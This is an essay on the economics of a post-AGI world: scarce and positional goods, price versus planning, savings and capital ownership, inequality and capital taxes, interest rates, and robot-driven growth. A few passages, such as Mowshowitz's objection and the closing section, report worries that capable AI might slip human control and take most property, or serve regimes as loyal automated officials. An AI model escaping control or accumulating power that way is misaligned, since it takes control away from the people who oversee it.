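Suppose 1,000 households with the same tastes all want to rent one of 100 beach houses, and the owners rent to the highest bidders. Each household will pay up to a quarter of its income. The 101st richest household earns $200,000 a year, so it offers up to $50,000. The 100 richest households get the houses by paying slightly more than that.

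AI then raises every household's income tenfold. The 101st household now earns $2 million and offers up to $500,000, so the rent rises about tenfold and the same 100 households get the houses. The other 900 can buy far more of everything else, but they still don't get a house on the beach.

Logarithmic utility gives this result if living in a beach house adds a fixed amount of wellbeing, h. A household with income y reaches its highest bid, p, when it would be equally happy with or without the house:

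ln(y − p) + h = ln(y)

The household's highest bid is p = y × (1 − e^(−h)), where y is its income. The bid is therefore the same fraction of income however rich the household becomes, and that fraction is a quarter if h is about 0.29.

If the wellbeing people get from ordinary goods levels off instead, as it must for money to become irrelevant, households bid an even larger share of their income for a home by the sea. Replacing ln(y) with −1/y gives a simple formula with that property. If households again start by offering a quarter of their income, they offer about 77 per cent of it once they are ten times richer, and the rent rises about 31-fold. They offer this much because more ordinary goods would add little to their wellbeing, and they still have more than twice their old income left. So money could still decide who lives by the sea even as ordinary goods matter less and less.

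Growth could also be uneven. A household whose income rose from $100,000 to $3 million while the others' rose tenfold would overtake the 101st household and probably outbid one of the previous winners for a house. Who gets a beach house depends on relative income, so an equal gain for everyone would not change the outcome.

Nobody in this example needs to care about status. Hirsch coined the term "positional good", and Tyssedal argues he meant any scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply. Economists now mostly follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with what other people have. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's kind "fixed-supply goods". A beach house can be both kinds, since one buyer may want to swim before breakfast and another may want a better house than their friends have.

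People would still compete for scarce things even if they had no price. Hirsch noted that unspoilt tourist destinations fill up when anyone can visit, and so lose what attracted the visitors. Applicants for leadership jobs spend ever longer in education, and he thought much of this effort was wasteful because the number of posts stays much the same.

Political influence is scarce in a similar way. If every campaign and lobby group spends ten times as much, their relative strength stays the same. Whether money buys influence depends on the law. Most countries ban vote buying but allow some private spending on campaigns.

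### Imas on human attention

A person's day has only 24 hours, so a particular person's attention would stay scarce however many machines there were. It would have a high price only if people still wanted it when a machine could do the same job. Restrepo doubts that many would, but the behavioural economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects people to spend more on it as they grow richer.

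Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and later decided this was a mistake. The company is now hiring more baristas per store, and its chief executive says that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats have led more customers to stay. Imas expects a similar preference for human service to support a "relational sector", in which the person who provides something is part of its value. He includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy, hospitality and crafts in this sector.

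Imas bases his main argument on the history of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Americans eat at least as much as they did then, but as they became richer they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved into factories and then services. Imas cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to people wanting different things as their incomes rise, and the rest to changes in relative prices, including the Baumol effect.

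How far spending shifts depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If, for illustration, the elasticity for human care were 1.3, a tenfold rise in income would raise spending on it about twentyfold and double its share of the budget. Surveys suggest that some human services have a high elasticity. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

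Imas thinks demand for these things is hard to satisfy because people want what others cannot have. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some people, chosen at random, could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. In a second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. The premium was only 21 per cent for AI-generated prints. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. That view may change as they get used to AI art, and a premium on prints is weak evidence of how much people would pay for a human nurse.

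A bigger difficulty is that AI will probably invent new things to buy. Rich people in the Middle Ages also spent more on musicians and servants than poor people did, and a forecaster then could have concluded that a richer society would spend most of its money on them. People are far richer now, but they also buy recorded music, cars and much else that didn't exist then, and live performers take a tiny share of spending. Today's rich households may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone will buy after AGI. This objection only partly weakens Imas's claim, because he accepts that labour's share of income may fall and argues only that it will not fall to zero.

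He also says his argument works best for rich countries, where growing incomes can pay for the shift. Poorer countries that depend on exporting standard goods could lose their customers without gaining a large relational sector. Even in rich countries, people who lose their jobs and own no capital will have nothing to spend on human services unless someone transfers income to them.

### What prices reveal

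A city could hand out its beach houses by lottery. The main argument for using prices instead is that they carry information nobody could otherwise collect.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, hard to put into words and often out of date by the time it reaches a planner. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek gave the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users use less or switch to other metals without having to know what happened.

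Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, distinguish between aggregating information (combining what is already known) and eliciting it (getting people to reveal it). They accept that computers can help a planner aggregate information, but doubt that AI could replace markets in eliciting it. People often cannot describe what they want until they face real choices at real prices. Hayek later developed a stronger view, that some of this information does not exist until they face those choices.

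If a planner asks 1,000 households how much they want one of the beach houses, each has a reason to exaggerate. A bid of $50,000 is more believable because the household would have to give up $50,000 worth of other things.

The argument also applies when the traders are AI systems. If many systems with separate owners and goals need the same electricity, prices can show which of them is willing to give up the most for it.

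But prices reflect ability to pay as well as desire. A rich household that would use a beach house for two weeks a year can outbid a poorer family that would live there all year. Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can fail to maximise welfare in this way, and would correct this with taxes and transfers.

### Could one superintelligence do better?

Some AI safety writers reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human organisation, would not need a market. It could talk to everyone at once, learn what each person wants, and direct robots to produce it. If it were also aligned, meaning it reliably pursued people's good, it could give the beach house to the family who would enjoy it most.

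The reply assumes that one system, or several with exactly the same goals, controls production. An exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, treats this as the one big exception to the argument for prices, because collecting information then only requires communication within a single agent. If rival companies, countries or AIs share control, each may gain by hiding what it knows, and they will need terms on which to trade. Somebody would also have to choose a single controller's goals. Even if it knew all 1,000 households perfectly, it would still have to decide whose enjoyment counted for more.

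The reply also assumes that an AI could find out what people want without making them pay for it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that planners face two separate obstacles. No known method can compute an exact plan for a whole economy before the data go out of date, and planners cannot learn people's true preferences unless people choose within a budget. A more powerful AI might overcome the first obstacle, but it would still have to learn preferences from records of choices people made under budgets.

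The computational obstacle looks weak, because a planner only needs to do better than real markets, which do not find the exact answer either. The point about budgets is stronger, but budgets need not be in ordinary money. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, gives its members a currency they can use only to bid for donated food. The bids show what each food bank is short of, and food banks that serve more poor people get larger budgets. A superintelligence could give everyone equal points, which would keep prices but end the advantage of being rich.

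People also have limited time, and an AI that had watched someone spend it for years might predict their choices better than they could. *Crisis without Collapse* says its argument would fail if someone demonstrated a way to reveal preferences without binding budgets.

Prices and planning can be combined in other ways. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board set prices, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a planner with a market in simulation. The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand, while the market adjusts prices until supply and demand match. Because the two start with different information, the simulation cannot show which is better at finding out what people want. In *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson imagines an AI that runs the economy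 and argues that setting quantities directly would bring back the incentive problems that hampered earlier planners. He treats controlling prices as the alternative.

AI could make economies more centralised without replacing markets altogether. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns the unspoken knowledge of local workers into data that headquarters can use. Their model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that early evidence largely supports these predictions. A very large firm can plan its own production, but it must still buy from and sell to others at a price.

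### How much do people care about their position?

Scarce goods would give money a role, but perhaps a minor one if few people cared about having more than others. To test whether people care, *Is More Always Better?* (Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, 1998) surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. It asked them to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared most about their relative position when it came to attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least when it came to holidays.

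*Is the positional bias an artefact?* (Celse, 2012) argues that the survey gave people who disliked inequality no good option. They might have chosen $50,000 to avoid being far behind, without wanting to be ahead. Celse repeated the survey with an added option in which everyone had the same amount, and most respondents chose it.

Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, asked 1,119 Americans to choose among the three options. In one version, they could earn $2,000 a month while others averaged $2,300, $1,700 while others averaged $1,400, or $1,700 like everyone else. The table gives the percentage who chose each option.

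| | More, but less than others | Less, but more than others | Less, and the same as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 | 43 | 25 |
| Score on a university entrance test | 27 | 55 | 19 |
| Size of family house | 37 | 25 | 38 |
| Size of apartment | 47 | 22 | 31 |
| Paid holiday | 42 | 25 | 34 |

People who choose to be ahead give up $300 of their own income to make others $900 poorer on average. Under the standard formula, at least a third of the value they get from an extra dollar must come from comparison with others. The same calculation gives 29 per cent for Solnick and Hemenway's question, so the two tests are about equally demanding. Even when people could choose equal incomes, Mageli found more who wanted to be ahead on income than Celse's result would suggest, but they were a minority.

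Only about a quarter of respondents wanted to be ahead on housing. This is surprisingly low, since Harvard Magazine reports that Hemenway expected people to judge visible things such as cars and summer homes by comparison. But Mageli asked about the size of a house, and people may care more about its location. Her respondents also had nothing at stake. When she offered incomes four times as high, the share who wanted to be ahead on income rose from 40 to 45 per cent, which is slight evidence that relative position matters more as people grow richer.

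*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) compares income with self-reported wellbeing among more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80 per cent of the countries, wellbeing followed a person's income rank within the country more closely than their absolute income. Moving from the bottom to the top of the national ranking was associated with a rise of about one point on a ten-point scale, and absolute income added nothing clear after accounting for rank.

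National wealth may still matter. People in the richest quarter of countries rated their lives about two points higher than those in the poorest quarter, and the researchers' adjustments for health spending and other national conditions remove some of the benefits that wealth pays for. The link with rank also disappeared when they adjusted income for household size. They suggest that people compare visible incomes, but a result that depends on how researchers measure income deserves some caution. *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income* (Brady, Curran and Carpiano, 2023), which followed the same people in the United States over time, also found that relative income predicted health and life satisfaction much better than absolute income did.

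### Would the remaining scarcities matter to most people?

Optimists can accept all of this and still argue that most people's material wants are limited. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 households already live without a beach house. If everyone had a comfortable home, good medical care and plenty of free time, many might hardly notice who owned the beach. Mageli's housing figures support this view. So does *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Celse et al., 2021), in which most respondents preferred equality in health to being healthier than others.

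Status may also be less scarce than land. In *At least you’re likable*, Willemyns replies to Imas that people need not compete in a single ranking. A town can have a best baker, a best chess player and a best singer, and new pastimes create new rankings. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and wellbeing was about 80 per cent weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement. This is a correlation, but it suggests that how much people mind being poorer than others depends partly on the society they live in.

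However, studies reviewed in *Standing in Others' Shoes* find that comparing incomes lowers wellbeing in rich countries, but not clearly in poorer ones, so concern about relative income might grow with abundance. Some scarce locations are also more than luxuries, such as a home near elderly parents or in the same city as friends.

The optimists' reply is weakest for political influence. Someone with no interest in status may be content with a small house and a monthly payment from the state, but more powerful people could stop the payment or change the laws that protect the house.

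## Should anyone still save or own capital?

A person who lives on a monthly payment from the state depends on whoever controls the state, while a person who owns shares or land has a claim of their own. The blogger L Rudolf L argued in an essay first posted around the turn of 2025 that this difference will grow. He thought money and capital would matter more after AGI than they do now, though he had often heard that money won't matter then.

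### What money could buy after AGI

Rich people today struggle to turn money into achievements because they need talented people to do the work. Samuel Langley had far more money to build an aeroplane than the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, but they flew first. Investors often cannot recognise talent until it has succeeded, and talented people may care more about their own projects than about a salary. Rudolf argues that AI removes both obstacles. Once one AI system proves to be an excellent engineer, anyone who can pay for the compute can run thousands of copies, which will work on whatever the buyer chooses.

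Most people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Governments rely on educated workers and soldiers, who can strike or refuse orders, and Rudolf thinks this explains much of why states have treated people better since the Industrial Revolution. A government whose AI systems did the work and the fighting could ignore its citizens with few consequences. A universal income would then last only as long as the government chose to keep paying it. Rudolf also doesn't expect voters to make wealth more equal before then, because he accepts the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that past large falls in inequality came from wars, revolutions, state collapse or pandemics.

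Rudolf worries more about a static society than about poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires gave away 1 per cent of their wealth, their fortunes would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to come to $500,000 for everyone on Earth. An economy that doubled every three months would grow that much in four years. The society he fears would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway that lives off AI instead of oil. Outsiders could no longer rise by founding a company or making a discovery, so a family's position would depend on what it owned when AGI arrived.

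Commenters replied that Roman emperors and Gilded Age industrialists also thought their power was permanent, until new technology displaced them. But the people who displaced old elites usually relied on workers, customers or soldiers whom those elites also needed, and Rudolf argues that AI ends this need.

Many readers took the essay as advice to get rich. Rudolf later added a note that his main concern was society losing any incentive to care about people. In the discussion he wrote that he was not really interested in whether anyone should save for AGI, and that starting with the phrase about money had probably been a mistake. He had already written that he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay.

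### How much is enough?

The commenters were more interested in saving than Rudolf was. One argued that living in a cheap flat to save half your income makes a large difference to your life today, whereas owning a whole planet would hardly be better than owning half of one. On this view, saving hard for life after AGI means giving up a lot for almost no benefit.

Another commenter answered that someone with twice the resources might live twice as long. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) develops the idea in response to a scenario in which wealth at the time of AGI turns into permanent rights over galaxies. It argues that usable energy limits how long a mind can live, so someone with a thousandth of the resources might live a thousandth as long. This matters only to people who value their millionth year of life about as much as next year, and even the poor in that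 scenario live for an extremely long time.

Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten around New Year 2026, responded to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared they had only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander joked that if a few people did end up owning everything, the worst outcome for everyone else would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander urged his readers to spend the last years before AGI on something future historians would admire.

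Scott Alexander calculated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. In that economy, he argued, someone with no savings could live as well as today if charity and government redistributed 1 per cent of wealth. He estimated that American governments already redistribute about 25 per cent of income, and charities about 2 per cent. He thought that going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would bring little more than pride.

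Alexander's figures assume that the stock market keeps up with the economy, and they ignore how long the growth would take. At 15 per cent a year, an economy takes 33 years to grow 100-fold. A worker who loses their job in the third year can't live on $25,000 for the remaining 30 years. Alexander accepts this and recommends savings for people who lose their jobs early.

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, a saved dollar adds R ÷ G times as much wellbeing as a dollar spent today, where R is the factor by which savings grow and G is the factor by which the saver's spending grows. The growth figures in this table are invented.

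| What happens | Growth of savings | Saver's later spending | Value of a saved dollar, compared with one spent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI does not arrive, and the saver retires as planned | 3-fold | Same as today | 3 |
| The saver loses their job and gets little help | 3-fold | Half of today's | 6 |
| Abundance, with savings in shares that keep up with the economy | 100-fold | 100 times today's | 1 |
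| Abundance, with savings in assets that lag behind | 10-fold | 100 times today's | 0.1 |
| Savings are lost to war, confiscation or human extinction | 0 | Any | 0 |

Someone who thought all five outcomes equally likely would value a saved dollar at about twice a spent one. Saving would stop being worthwhile only if they put the combined chance of the last two outcomes at about 70 per cent and split the rest evenly. If extra spending stops adding to wellbeing beyond some point, the values in both abundance rows fall towards zero, but the first two rows still justify some saving. One commenter similarly advised people to plan mainly for futures in which their choices can make a difference.

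The type of capital people own matters as well as the amount. A commenter on Rudolf's essay doubted that an AI would trade resources for paper currency, but expected a power station that supplies AI to remain valuable as long as its owners kept their title to it. Alexander noted that anyone can buy shares in Google, or get an indirect stake in private AI companies through Amazon and Microsoft, but he advised against putting 75 per cent of one's money into such a stock.

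Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, treats AI shares as a kind of insurance because they would pay most if AI took away their owner's livelihood. Investors in Chen's model pay extra for this protection, so high AI share prices need not mean that investors expect high profits. Most people cannot buy into private AI companies, so the insurance is incomplete and the government has a reason to make transfers. Chen is a Federal Reserve economist, but AI agents wrote the whole paper except its preface.

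### Why the gap could keep widening

In the December 2025 essay that compared capital to hammers, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how unequal a fully automated economy would become. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements, but will probably be right once machines can replace workers.

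The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. If a tenth of the population shared all the income equally and the rest had none, it would be 0.9. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same rate of return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

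But some kinds of capital would probably do better than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or AI. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel therefore use an illustrative Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income inequality after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

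Inequality would stay at that level if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Otherwise it would keep growing. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and one family reinvests half of its income while another reinvests 80 per cent. Their fortunes grow by 10 and 16 per cent a year. If they start with equal wealth, the second family is 14 times as rich as the first after 50 years. If the second family also earns 25 per cent on its capital, it is almost 80 times as rich.

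Rich families often earn higher returns on their investments, because some of the fastest-growing companies are private and accept only large investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Today some new founders become richer than families with old fortunes, but in a fully automated economy, AI systems owned by investors would be the entrepreneurs. A family that spent its capital would have no wages to rebuild it.

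### Would anyone mind, and would people still be the owners?

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. This assumes that the owners or the state would share what the robots make, which Rudolf disputes.

Thompson also thinks new jobs will appear, as they did when machines took over most farm work. Like Imas, he expects people to want things made by other people. He argues that if envy survives abundance, the desire for human company should too. Trammell and Patel's argument does not require every job to disappear. It only requires machines to offer alternatives good enough that people do not shift most of their spending to the human versions. In a footnote, Thompson says he encourages his daughter to pursue art and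 is also working hard to build up capital for her.

His third doubt is whether such a capable AI would stay under human control and obey the property law of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his central objection in *Dos Capital* (2026). He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but finds the premises implausible, including that humans survive, keep control of AI and still own most capital. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. If they could not, he expects they would find it hard to trade at all.

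The objection is serious. It weakens the case for accumulating a fortune more than the case for modest savings, because a fortune pays off mainly after AI has become very powerful, when human property claims are least secure. It also weakens Alexander's reassurance, since people can receive a share of a philanthropist's galaxy only if the philanthropist still owns the galaxy.

Mowshowitz doesn't mind inequality in itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he shares the fear that great wealth turns into political power.

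Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether labour's share of income would fall to zero. People add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss in value and the return savers require for waiting. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones replace them. Albrecht suggests a loss of 30 per cent a year, so if savers require 3 per cent, a machine would have to earn 33 per cent a year. If returns fell below that, people would stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

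The condition is demanding because returns would have to stay high forever, even when land or energy ran short. The argument about obsolescence is less convincing. Chips become obsolete because new ones do the same work more cheaply. If that cost falls by 25 per cent a year, it drops to about 6 per cent of its original level in ten years, so each new machine has to earn far less to be worth building. Capital has usually received between 20 and 40 per cent of income in rich countries, so even a share of 70 per cent would make ownership much more important than it is now.

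### Paying for a universal income

Because almost nobody would earn much from work, a government that wanted to limit inequality would have to tax capital or what its owners spend. Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. They argue that it would have to be global because owners can move capital by building new machines elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with equal capital and owners put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, it would take a year at most.

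Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers refuse to invest for less than 4 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax on returns means that only machines earning at least 8 per cent get built, so workers have fewer machines, produce less and earn lower wages. A global agreement stops owners from moving their capital but can't make them save. Mowshowitz replies that the government can give the revenue to the workers. In the standard model Albrecht uses, this would not fully compensate them, because in the long run their wages fall by more than the tax raises.

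The answer changes once machines can fully replace workers. In Restrepo's model, a nurse's wage depends on the compute needed to replace the nurse. Building fewer data centres would not lower that wage, although it could slow the discoveries that make wages grow. Albrecht's warning is therefore strongest during the transition, and Trammell and Patel's proposal makes most sense afterwards.

They concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend on saving. In the earlier example of a machine-driven economy, $100 of equipment produced $40 a year, people reinvested half of that, and the economy grew 15 per cent a year. Suppose a tax takes a tenth of output for a universal income, all of it from investment. Growth falls to 11 per cent, and after 50 years output is 184 times its starting level, compared with 1,083 times without the tax. The universal income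 alone would then be 18 times what the average person originally produced. Everyone would be rich despite the large loss of growth, which is why Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough if people could still enforce it.

A flat tax on spending could fund an equal income for everyone and would avoid most of the damage to saving, as Trammell acknowledged in a later addition to the essay. But ownership would still become more concentrated, and political power might too.

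*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests giving everyone shares in future resources that they cannot sell. After the fall of the Soviet Union, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies but largely sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had gained control. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also prevent some trades that would have benefited both sides.

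All these schemes need political support. Two common defences of inequality, that it rewards hard work and that anyone might become rich, would be much weaker if nobody got rich by working. But people would also have lost their leverage. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, since technology could give many of them dangerous weapons. Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could lose influence to AI, answered that this would give governments a reason to see their own populations as a threat. Rudolf advises securing the state's benevolence while people still have the power to demand it.

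### A race to save that changes nobody's position

If ownership at the time of AGI decides everyone's later income, people have a reason to compete for it now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition. In the model, AI takes over all work on some unknown date, and the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. In the main case, each household receives AI labour in proportion to its wealth on that date, so a household 10 per cent richer than average gets 10 per cent more AI labour than average.

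The competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. Suppose two households have $100,000 each, and AI labour will be worth $1 million in total. Each household can spend another $20,000 on itself or add it to its savings. The table shows what the first household gets, in thousands of dollars, counting its extra spending and its share of AI labour.

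| | Second household spends | Second household saves |
|---|---|---|
| First household spends | 520 | 475 |
| First household saves | 545 | 500 |

Each household does better by saving, whatever the other does. So both save, and each gets 500 instead of the 520 it would have had if neither had saved. They still split the AI labour equally.

The households in Maresca's model are identical, so they all save the same amount and nobody's share changes. They start by saving about 80 per cent of output, which he admits is extreme. Without the competition, they would save less than usual and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they would expect to be much richer later.

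The effect on interest rates depends on when people expect AGI. The one-year rate rises to 9.85 per cent with a timeline based on the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and to 16.34 per cent with a timeline from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose forecasts gave more weight to early dates. Without the competition, the rate is about 3 per cent under either timeline. In this model only productive capital gives a household a claim on AI labour, so anyone who lends money gives up part of that claim and wants a high rate for doing so. The return from using capital in production falls, because everyone is accumulating so much of it.

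Two of Maresca's assumptions may make the race look more wasteful than it is. He fixes the total amount of AI labour, but extra saving could pay for more chips and robots, which would make society richer. He also assumes that everyone starts with equal wealth. If some households were richer or could save more, the race could change their relative positions, as in Trammell and Patel's account.

### What interest rates can tell us

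Interest rates looked like a way to find out whether investors expect AGI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Under logarithmic utility the relationship is

1 + r = (1 + g) ÷ β

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the expected growth of spending, and β measures patience. If β is 0.99, expected growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of about 31 per cent.

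Fear of extinction also raises real interest rates, because nobody wants to be repaid after everyone is dead. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a true post-scarcity society, which Musk forecasts, could raise them too, since repayment is useless to people who already have everything they want. With expected growth of 2 per cent, a 5 per cent chance each year that repayment becomes worthless, for either reason, raises the real rate from 3 to about 8.5 per cent.

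In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within those decades or financial markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since 2020, but by far less than they would have if people expected explosive growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* that many estimates of the US neutral real rate, the rate once temporary shocks have faded, have risen by about 1 percentage point. In the formula above, one extra point of expected growth would be enough to explain this. A Reuters columnist reports that Barclays expects rising productivity and heavy investment to keep the neutral rate higher, but adds that inflation from oil prices has also pushed up long-term rates.

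News about AI does not seem to have caused the increase. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the neutral rate during the three-day windows around AI releases, and found that the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In the simplest model, this means the releases made investors expect slightly slower growth in their spending or a slightly lower chance of extinction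 or post-scarcity. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors think post-scarcity less likely.

More plausible explanations depend on who owns what. In a second paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. According to Blockworks, this happens because workers who live on their pay and cannot access riskier investments save desperately. Their demand for safe assets pushes the rate down. Alternatively, investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 0.7 points.

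Andrews and Farboodi cite research by Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Ownership may explain the difference. Investors may expect the gains from downloadable models to spread more widely, in which case fewer people would need to save against losing out. Other differences between the releases could also explain the result.

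High interest rates could mean that people expect either abundance or rivalry. Someone who expects everyone to be rich in ten years saves less, so borrowers must pay more. Someone who expects wealth to determine their share of AI saves more, but puts the money into capital and lends only at a high rate. Low rates would not show which outcome people expect either, because Maresca's second model predicts them when many workers are frightened and own no shares.

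How much people save is a better clue than interest rates to whether they expect to compete for control of AI. In Maresca's first model, interest rates rise either way, but households run down their capital when they expect only abundance and save most of their income when they also compete for control of AI. People would also save more if they simply feared losing their jobs, so it also matters what they buy. People competing for control of AI would buy shares and data centres, while people afraid of unemployment would put their money in bank deposits and government bonds.

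## Why would competitiveness matter if abundance is coming?

People who buy shares in data centres because they want some control over AI are betting that their position during the transition will still count after it. Governments make a similar bet when they subsidise chip factories. The reasoning behind both has four premises:

1. Scarcity lasts through a transition of some length.
2. People make decisions during the transition that have lasting effects.
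3. Economic strength buys influence over those decisions.
4. It makes a difference who has that influence.

The premises are compatible with Musk's forecast, since someone could expect abundance by 2050 and still want their country to be strong in 2035. But the argument works only if all four are true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all of them were. That could still justify a lot of effort if the stakes are high, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

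### How long would things stay scarce?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a transition that starts slowly and speeds up. They define AGI more narrowly than usual, as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI in this sense could arrive years before robots can build a house.

They estimate how fast robots could multiply afterwards. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. It can work almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in under six months. If its owner spends all the earnings on more robots, their number doubles about twice a year. Factories would multiply more slowly. If automated factories take two years to build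 an equal number of new ones, and three-quarters of them are building factories, their number doubles about every two and a half years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that manufacturers were making around 10,000 humanoid robots a year when they wrote. Reaching a billion a year, or one for every eight people, would take about 17 doublings, which is roughly eight years at the robots' pace and 41 at the factories' pace. The actual time could be longer, because robots would earn less as they became common, or shorter, because better designs could speed up each doubling. But both estimates leave years in which chips, power and factories are scarce.

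If machines could double in number every week, nobody would have time to build up an economic position during the transition. Fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week in ideal conditions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as a hint of how fast machines might one day reproduce. At one doubling a week, 17 doublings would take four months. Anyone who already controlled the first such machines might control most of the world's industry by then, so a very short transition would make the starting position matter more.

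### Which decisions would last?

The argument for lasting effects starts with how fast technology could advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. That growth makes little difference to science while AI does a small part of the research. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI's contribution, and they think a century of technological progress could then take less than ten years.

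To show what this might be like, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The United States starts its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the government had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

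People might decide badly in haste but could still correct their mistakes later, so MacAskill and Moorhouse look for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Like Rudolf, they worry about automated armies and civil services, which might never desert a dictator. A regime could copy its values exactly from one generation of AI officials to the next. A leading country or company could also buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their importance, or put solar farms on the high seas and in space, where the law is unclear.

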